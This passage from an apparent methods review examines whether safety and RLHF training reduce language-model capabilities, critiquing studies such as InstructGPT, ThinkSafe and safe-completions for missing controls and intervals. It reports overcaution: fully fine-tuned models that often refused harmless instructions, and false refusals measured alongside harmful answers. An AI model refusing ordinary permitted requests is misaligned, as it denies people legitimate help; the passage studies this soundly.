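LoRA also seems to work on ordinary chat models, despite the theory's prediction. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. For the Qwen model, LoRA cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 40.05 to 7.80 per cent, and the model's scores for chat, knowledge, maths and code all stayed within 2 per cent of the original. The team labels changes under 2 per cent as approximately no loss.

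That label isn't an equivalence test. The Qwen model's score on MATH-500 fell from 71.2 to 70.2, which is within the margin of 2 per cent of the original score, or 1.4 points. But if the two versions disagreed on 10 per cent of the 500 questions, the 90 per cent interval for the change would run from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 3.3, well past the margin. The model's MMLU score fell by 0.96 points. With the same rate of disagreement on the full 14,042 questions, that would be a real but small loss. For the Mistral model, even LoRA reduced the MMLU score by 3.5 points, from 56.8 to 53.4.

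Full fine-tuning on the same safety data did much more damage. The Llama model's MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3 per cent. Forgetting facts would not push a model so far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the team found that such models often refused harmless instructions. When the team added 12,000 general examples to the safety data, the score rose to 63.4 per cent, well above the original 54.5. The original score was therefore a poor measure of what the model knew, and the change in score after safety training combines the effects of refusals, lost knowledge and easier access to existing knowledge.

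One experiment comes close to a harmless-data control. Mou and colleagues trained one LoRA version of Llama on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 code examples. Both lost more general performance than the safety-trained version, which is evidence against the idea that training on refusals is especially harmful. However, the examples weren't matched in length or format, and the finance and code data could have been lower in quality.

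This work reduces the tax for chat models, but it can't refute the claim about reasoning models, which the paper explicitly leaves for future research.

### Training examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suggest that the main cause is a mismatch between the safety data and the way the model normally writes. In their method, the model rephrases each example's reasoning and answer before training on it. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the rewriting task, a filter rejects it and the original text is used instead. They used full fine-tuning with the same settings for the original and rewritten data.

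| Model and DirectRefusal data | Average reasoning score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, before training | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B, original data | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| s1.1-7B, rewritten data | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-32B, before training | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| s1.1-32B, original data | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| s1.1-32B, rewritten data | 60.1 | 93.9 |

Rewriting reduced the loss from 39 to 9 points in the smaller model and from 21 to 8 in the larger one, though the safety gain was slightly smaller. It helped less with STAR-1, a dataset whose reasoning already runs to several paragraphs. The smaller model's average on that dataset rose only from 40.7 to 44.1.

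In the published example of a rewritten refusal, the reasoning became "For safety, I must not answer this question", which is still one sentence. If most rewrites were this short, short reasoning alone can't have caused most of the original loss. But rewriting did more than bring the refusals closer to the model's own style. It also replaced 1,000 copies of one sentence with varied wording, and in the example it made the answer more helpful by suggesting legal alternatives. Rewrites by a different model, with the same length and variety, would help separate these effects.

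Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning scores fell as the model's answers moved away from those of the starting model. This is weaker support than it seems, because they compared the answers on MATH-500 problems, and a model that stops solving maths problems will write different answers to them whatever the reason.

The paper's scores also need some caution. It reports 19.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, whereas Mou and colleagues measured 71.2. The paper's test set-up seems to have missed most of that model's correct answers and may have missed some of the trained models' too. In a test of LoRA with compressed weights, five of the eight scores after training on the original DirectRefusal data are identical to the starting model's, including three of the four safety scores. Either the training barely worked or the table contains a mistake.

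The model needed few examples to learn to refuse, which may be the most useful result for estimating the tax. With ten DirectRefusal examples, the smaller model's average safety score reached 89.3, compared with 99.5 for 1,000. In a separate experiment, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent as the number of examples grew, starting from 100. Much of the loss may therefore have come from training long after the model had learned to refuse. Reasoning scores for the ten-example models would test this, but the paper doesn't report them.

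The study substantially reduces the alignment tax and shows that part of it came from the choice of data. Losses of 8 or 9 points remain even with rewritten refusals, and their cause is unknown because the study had no placebo.

### ThinkSafe

Lee and colleagues go further and have the model write its own safety data from scratch. In their method, ThinkSafe, they tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and answer. They also collect the model's normal answers to harmless requests. They remove unsafe responses with a safety classifier and train the model on the rest with LoRA.

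For Qwen3-4B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2 to 9.6 per cent, while the average reasoning score rose from 74.5 to 77.2. Across all nine models, reasoning rose by an average of 0.8 points. This gain over the starting models doesn't prove that the tax is zero or negative, because the training data includes many harmless questions with full reasoning, and practice on them could have raised the scores and hidden a loss from the refusals. An arm trained on the harmless half alone would have shown whether this happened.

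The comparison with SafeChain is more informative. Both methods draw their prompts from the same dataset, train for three epochs and use LoRA, but a much larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses. Models trained on their own responses scored higher on reasoning in eight of nine cases, and by 2.7 points on average across all nine. SafeChain also made some models less safe. Qwen3-32B, like LIMO-32B, got worse at reasoning without becoming safer on the test used. Its reasoning score fell by 2.9 points, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject rose from 5.1 to 46.7 per cent.

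Two further experiments suggest that features of the data other than refusal affect reasoning. Lee and colleagues took two models of similar size from different families and trained each on the dataset the other had written. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. In another test, they kept ThinkSafe's harmless examples unchanged but removed the reasoning from its refusals. Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 77.2 to 57.8, but the decline was only 2 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.5 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Training on refusals without reasoning can therefore cause large losses, at least in some models. This is consistent with the rewriting result, because one sentence of reasoning may be enough to keep a model reasoning before it answers.

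A model's own words aren't always the best training data, as the *Safety Mid-Training* test showed.

Unequal dataset sizes also weaken the main comparison, since DirectRefusal has 1,000 examples and SafeChain has 40,000. Lee and colleagues matched the amount of data for only one other method, SafePath, which trains the model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a sentence about safety. Using the same prompts, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.4 on reasoning with SafePath and 78.5 with ThinkSafe, both above its starting score of 76.1. At this matched size, ThinkSafe's advantage was in safety rather than reasoning, with a combined rate of harmful answers and false refusals of 4.5 per cent, compared with 11.5 for SafePath. ThinkSafe weakens the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable and shows that much of the loss depended on the training recipe, but it doesn't measure how much the refusals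 themselves reduce reasoning performance.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues also address this gap by training Qwen3-0.6B with a reward for safe answers. The model became safer, and its reasoning score went from 45.0 to 45.7. This is only one very small model, but the result gives no sign of a large tax.

### The arm that would settle it

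The large drop after full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal is well established, since it appeared in all seven reasoning models that Huang, Xue, Xie and their co-authors trained this way. Most of this drop was very likely avoidable, because in the follow-up studies LoRA and rewritten data each preserved much more reasoning while still making models refuse. Safety training therefore doesn't have to cause a large loss. None of these studies trained a matched placebo, so it remains unknown whether the content of refusals causes a smaller loss of its own.

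The missing arm is s1.1-32B trained with the same settings as DirectRefusal on the short-refusal placebo described earlier, in which every example has the same one-sentence reasoning. If its MATH500 score also fell to about 49, the refusals would have caused no loss beyond what any such training causes. If it stayed near 92, the refusals would account for almost all of the 43-point drop. SafeChain needs its own placebo, with harmless questions and several paragraphs of reasoning from the same author as SafeChain's.

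Repeating these arms with LoRA would be a harder test, because the remaining tax is probably small. With one answer to each of the 728 questions, and arms that disagree on 10 per cent of them, the test could not reliably show that the tax was below about 3.4 points, even if the true tax were zero. It therefore needs more questions as well as a placebo.

For full fine-tuning, training time is not an obstacle. At the speeds Huang and colleagues report, five runs each of DirectRefusal, SafeChain and their two placebos would take about four hours on the eight GPUs they used.

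## How published tax claims meet the requirements

Several published claims, including Huang and colleagues' claim about reasoning models, have shaped what researchers believe about the alignment tax. Some of the most influential came from Anthropic and OpenAI between 2021 and 2023, and most of these suggested that large models lose little from alignment. The researchers were mainly trying to show that a new method worked, and they had no protocol to follow for measuring the tax. The nine-item checklist still helps to show which conclusions each result can support.

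### When the weights stay the same

Askell and colleagues tested an alignment method that involves no training. Before each question, they put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They compared models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without this prompt. Both conditions use the same weights, so forgetting, learning rates and training seeds can't explain a difference, and researchers don't need to train a control.

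On two tests of writing short Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, it caused a small loss that varied little with model size. The prompt also improved the models' choices on about 200 comparisons of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team wrote these comparisons after the prompt, so it can't have fitted the prompt to them, but it could have unintentionally favoured the prompt's style when writing them.

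With the prompt, the team also presented each question as a message from a human to an assistant, so the two conditions differed in format as well. Formatting changes moved Lambada scores by much more than the prompt did, so the small loss on Lambada may have nothing to do with alignment. Askell and colleagues suspect that the prompt confuses small models, but any 4,600-word prompt might do the same. A neutral prompt of the same length and layout, such as 14 conversations between friends about gardening, would have separated the effect of the prompt's content from the effects of its length and layout.

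Short test questions also miss one certain loss, the space the prompt takes up. The models could read at most 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt uses about 6,000 of them, at the usual ratio of about four tokens to three English words. That leaves only about a quarter of the space for the user's text and the model's answer. A model asked to summarise a long document would do much worse with the prompt, regardless of its coding score.

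To free the space the prompt takes up, the team used a method they call context distillation. They trained a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original model gives with it. Because this training changes the weights, the small loss they found on Lambada for the distilled models needs to be compared with a trained control. A model distilled in the same way from a neutral prompt would be suitable.

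### What InstructGPT lost

The best-known measurement of an alignment tax comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then applied RLHF. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. Most of the loss disappeared when the team mixed updates on GPT-3's original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

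These are the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

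Without the pretraining text, the model's scores after training were 17.8 points lower on SQuADv2 and about 13 points lower on translation than before. With it, the model gained slightly on SQuADv2 and lost about 3 points on translation. The paper's text lists SQuADv2 among the tests on which the improved model still trails GPT-3, but this is true only without worked examples, where the improved model scored 59.85 and GPT-3 scored 64.30.

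On DROP, the measured loss depended heavily on the prompt. The improved model scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 without worked examples, but only 1.9 points below with them. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone lost 11.7 points without examples and gained 0.6 with them. Much of the 12.3-point loss probably came from a change in style, because the scoring rule compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer and deducts points for extra words. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences will therefore score badly until examples show it the expected form.

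GPT-3 is the only comparison model for these scores, so they include any generic forgetting. The size of that error depends on the choice of control. Training the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. A matched-compute baseline trained on 1.6 per cent more ordinary text would probably have scored close to GPT-3, unless raising the learning rate again had damaged it. Nobody trained a model by reinforcement learning on some other reward, but such a model might have scored much lower.

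The tuning may have inflated the drop in benchmark scores, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the learning rate for reinforcement learning by human ratings of the answers, without considering those scores. They set the strength of the pretraining mix partly by results on SQuADv2 and DROP, so those two benchmarks may exaggerate how well this remedy works. Translation and HellaSwag are therefore better tests of it.

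The remedy also doubled the training time, because the model trained on eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement-learning episode. The last two columns therefore compare recipes with unequal compute, and no arm tested the same amount of extra training on other data. Increasing the penalty on KL divergence, which needed no extra training, did not restore the smallest model's scores, even at 100 times the default.

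Ouyang and colleagues repeated only one run, for the model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it with three seeds for twice the usual length. On DROP and SQuADv2 it started above GPT-3 and ended slightly below, so the sign of its tax depended on when training stopped.

Two other models came close to being controls. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. It cut T0 from 96 million examples to 1 million to make it comparable in size to FLAN, which had 1.2 million. It tried more than one configuration for each model and chose the final checkpoint by reward-model score. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers over the FLAN model's in 78 per cent of comparisons, and over the T0 model's in 79 per cent.

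This comparison controls for the starting model and for instruction tuning in general, so it is good evidence that the contractors' data taught GPT-3 something that public tasks did not. But it measured preference, and the paper's table of benchmark results omits both models. Their scores on translation or reading would have come much closer to a tax estimate. Researchers would first have to remove any tests that overlap with FLAN or T0, since both consist of such tasks.

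InstructGPT is also a poor guide to the tax of safety training, because the losses in the table came from teaching the model to be helpful. During training, the contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions.

### Gains that prompting can match

Bai and colleagues found an alignment bonus in large models. Their experiments on code show where such a bonus can come from.

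"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" started from models already fine-tuned on Python and applied RLHF with conversations that contained almost no code. RLHF lowered the HumanEval scores of small models and raised those of large ones. To elicit the best performance from the 52-billion-parameter models, the paper tried ten combinations of sampling settings, with and without RLHF, and used the best combination for each model. The RLHF model scored higher at every number of tries up to 100.

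It then gave the model without RLHF a prompt containing a couple of code examples, and that model did slightly better than the RLHF model. So RLHF made the coding model easier to use, but it gave no coding bonus over a well-prompted model without RLHF, and perhaps carried a small tax. When the prompt contained faulty code, which usually lowers performance, the RLHF models had no advantage either.

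The losses in small models are also hard to interpret. The team collected its human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models and notes that this data may have suited the large models better. Small models therefore learned from conversations unlike their own, which caused avoidable losses in the later studies of reasoning models. The multiple-choice format also helped large models and hurt small ones. Either the data or the format could explain part of the difference between small and large models, so the result doesn't establish that small models must lose more. The coding comparison leaves out the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable.

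The largest models gained on every test in the benchmark average except TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. The team also trained models for helpfulness alone, which could have isolated the effect of harmlessness training, but the published average uses the raw models as its baseline.

### GPT-4's exam average

In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

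The comparison has several strengths. OpenAI gave both models a similar prompt with worked explanations, which suits a base model. It left out essay questions because its way of asking them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. For most exams, it also settled its method on a separate practice paper before running the final paper once.

OpenAI published no interval, but it did publish the number of questions in each exam, 3,338 in total. Treating the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

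$$SE = \frac{1}{28}\sqrt{\sum_{e}\frac{p_e(1-p_e)+q_e(1-q_e)}{n_e}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

where $p_e$ and $q_e$ are the base and RLHF models' scores on exam $e$ and $n_e$ is its number of questions. The tax is −0.3 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.8 to 2.1. That would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2. With the individual answers, a paired analysis would give a narrower interval.

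The exam scores show no sign that RLHF helped with some subjects and hurt others. After RLHF, the model scored 13 points lower in microeconomics (4 questions out of 30) and 13 points higher in chemistry (8 out of 60). But the differences across all 28 exams have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and chance alone would produce about 7.9 if the models' errors were independent.

Whether the average shows a gain or a loss depends on how the exams are weighted. The RLHF model got three more questions right than the base model on the AMC 12, a maths contest with 25 questions. Leaving out that exam turns the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of 0.1. If every question counts equally, the RLHF model got 7 fewer right, a tax of 0.2 points with a 90 per cent interval from −1.4 to 1.8. But a medical exam and three sommelier exams then make up 62 per cent of the weight, and few people would choose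 medicine and wine as the main test of a general assistant.

Elsewhere, the same report shows that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, but that this match, called calibration, was much worse after post-training. Calibration belongs in a benchmark portfolio, so the claim that capability hardly changed holds for exam accuracy but not for all of the model's capabilities.

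As with Bai and colleagues' comparison, the raw baseline could hide a loss from learning to refuse. OpenAI measured its main safety improvements, such as an 82 per cent reduction in responses to requests for disallowed content, against GPT-3.5. These safety improvements can't be compared with the exam scores because the exam comparison used a different baseline.

### A controlled comparison of two safety methods

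OpenAI ran a much better controlled experiment in 2025, but it answers a different question. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two ways of training a model to be safe. (This is a different Yuan from the author of the study on company filings.) One rewards the model for refusing requests that seem harmful. The other, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. It multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, each between 0 and 1:

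$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous answer gets nothing, however helpful it is. A safe answer earns more if it gives general information or suggests an alternative than if it only declines.

The team trained two models with a set-up like that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training mix were the same, so the method of safety training was the only intended difference. They tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt.

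The new method made the model safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the others. Among safe answers, the new model's were slightly more helpful on harmless prompts and scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale on malicious ones. People who compared the two models' answers to 2,000 of the prompts judged 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe and 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the other model in 30 per cent, with ties in the rest.

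Neither arm went without safety training, so the experiment can't show how much either method costs. Let $S_R$ be the score of the model trained to refuse, $S_O$ that of the model trained on the safety of its output, and $S_C$ that of a control without safety training. The difference between the two taxes is

$$T_R - T_O = (E[S_C]-E[S_R]) - (E[S_C]-E[S_O]) = E[S_O]-E[S_R]$$

Subtracting one method's tax from the other's cancels out the control's score, so taxes of 6 and 5 points would give the same difference as taxes of 1 and 0. But if the new method doesn't make answers to harmless prompts more helpful than they would be without any safety training, refusal training must reduce their helpfulness by at least the measured difference.

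The paper has no results for maths, coding or general knowledge, so even the difference between the methods reflects only how helpful the models are on sensitive subjects. The automatic helpfulness scores cover only the answers that a grader judged safe. If one model answers a difficult question safely but vaguely and the other answers it dangerously, the question lowers only the first model's average. The human comparisons avoid this problem because people compared both answers to every prompt.

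Yuan and colleagues also compared the older o3 model with GPT-5 and found larger improvements. As they acknowledge, the models differ in architecture, data and overall ability, so the larger improvements are weak evidence about the effect of the training method. A third arm in the smaller experiment would be more valuable. OpenAI could estimate both taxes by training the same model with ordinary data in place of the safety data and running standard benchmarks on all three arms.

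### The claims against the checklist

The table adds six studies described in earlier sections. "Part" means the claim partly meets the requirement. A question mark means the relevant information is missing or unclear in the published account, which isn't evidence that the claim fails the requirement. A dash means the requirement doesn't apply.

| Claim | 1. Comparison stated | 2. Compute matched | 3. Control without alignment | 4. Checkpoints | 5. Seeds | 6. Portfolio fixed | 7. Intervals | 8. Safety gain | 9. Materials |
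|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt costs large models little (Askell and colleagues) | Met | Met | Part | – | – | ? | ? | Met | Part |
| Pretraining text removes most of InstructGPT's loss (Ouyang and colleagues) | Met | No | No | Part | Part | No | Part | Met | Part |
| RLHF helps large models (Bai and colleagues) | Met | No | No | ? | ? | ? | ? | Part | Part |
| RLHF leaves exam scores unchanged (*GPT-4 Technical Report*) | Met | No | No | No | No | Part | No | Part | No |
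| Judging outputs beats training refusals (Yuan and colleagues) | Met | Met | No | ? | ? | No | Part | Met | Part |
| Safety data leaves helpfulness constant (Meta, Llama 2) | Met | Part | Met | ? | ? | ? | ? | Part | ? |
| RLHF trades capability for reward (Lin, Lin and colleagues) | Met | No | No | Met | No | ? | No | Part | ? |
| Safety data barely changes other scores (Lambert and colleagues, Tülu 3) | Met | Part | Met | ? | ? | ? | ? | Met | Met |
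| Safety training harms reasoning (Huang and colleagues) | Met | No | No | ? | ? | ? | No | Part | Part |
| Training on good traits costs nothing (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Met | Met | Met | ? | No | ? | Part | Met | ? |
| Losses differ by task (Yuan, company filings) | Met | No | No | Met | Met | Met | Part | ? | ? |

Some of the marks are matters of judgement. Although the FLAN and T0 models exist, InstructGPT gets "No" for the control because they have no benchmark scores. InstructGPT also gets "No" for the portfolio because the team used two of the tests to choose a setting. The safe-completions study gets "No" for the portfolio because it has no capability tests. Huang and colleagues get "Part" for the safety gain because their test and their training requests came from the same collection.

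The claims in the table are influential or instructive, not a random sample of the literature, so the counts below don't show how common each weakness is. The table also leaves out the system cards of the leading models of late 2026, so it can't show whether developers now publish matched comparisons.

All eleven claims specify a comparison model, and ten report some kind of safety gain. Only three fully match compute, and only three have a proper control without the alignment content. Only Jagadeesh and colleagues' study does both. Only Yuan's claim about company filings rests on both several seeds of the model it describes and a portfolio fixed in advance. None of the claims gives an interval that combines variation between questions and between training runs.

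Yuan's study has the best statistics but no control. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the best control but ran each arm only once.

### Which way the errors run

Missing controls can bias the estimated tax upward or downward. When researchers train a model on a narrow set of alignment data and compare it with its starting checkpoint, the measured tax includes losses from forgetting and poor tuning. This probably inflated the losses reported by Huang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Yuan, as well as InstructGPT's losses when trained without the pretraining text. Tests that demand a short answer inflated some of these losses further.

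When researchers compare a raw model with one that has had broad post-training, gains from learning to follow instructions can hide a loss. Bai et al. and OpenAI's GPT-4 team both made this comparison and found no loss on average. Measuring only a narrow outcome can also hide a tax. Meta judged helpfulness with its own reward model, and the GPT-4 exam average doesn't include calibration.

Most papers that report a large tax used a comparison that exaggerates losses, and the two best-known reports of no tax used one that conceals them. These flaws could explain much of the apparent disagreement, even if alignment has a similar effect in both groups of studies. The studies that left alignment data out of a full training mix avoid the worst of both errors. They found little or no loss, but they tested only one or two models and reported no uncertainty intervals.

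Small taxes and small bonuses are equally unreliable when a paper omits multiple seeds and confidence intervals, because the omission doesn't consistently bias the estimate in either direction. This applies to the 0.3-point difference in the GPT-4 comparison and the 7-point coding gain of OpenAI's trait model.

### Which claims survive

Askell and colleagues showed that a long prompt about good conduct did not make large models worse at writing short functions. This result doesn't extend to long inputs, where the prompt takes up most of the available space.

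Ouyang and colleagues' main finding also holds. Scores fell by 13 to 18 points on tests with thousands of questions, which is far too much to be noise in the questions, and mixing in pretraining text removed most of the drop. How much of the original drop was due to alignment is unknown. The finding is best read as a comparison of two recipes, the better of which takes twice as much training time.

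The evidence supports only a weaker form of the claims that RLHF preserves or improves large models' capabilities. RLHF as a whole left GPT-4's average exam accuracy within about 3 points of the base model's, and it raised the scores of Bai and colleagues' large models when the prompt had no examples. Neither result supports the stronger claim that learning to be harmless doesn't reduce a model's capabilities. The Tülu 3 ablation is better evidence for that claim, but it covers only one stage of training.

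Yuan and colleagues' conclusion holds as a claim about two methods of safety training, but it doesn't establish the size of either method's tax. Jagadeesh and colleagues' finding of no large loss also holds, but the apparent gains in capability need to be replicated. Lin, Huang, Yuan and their respective colleagues measured real losses with the recipes they used, but their data can't show that alignment caused those losses.
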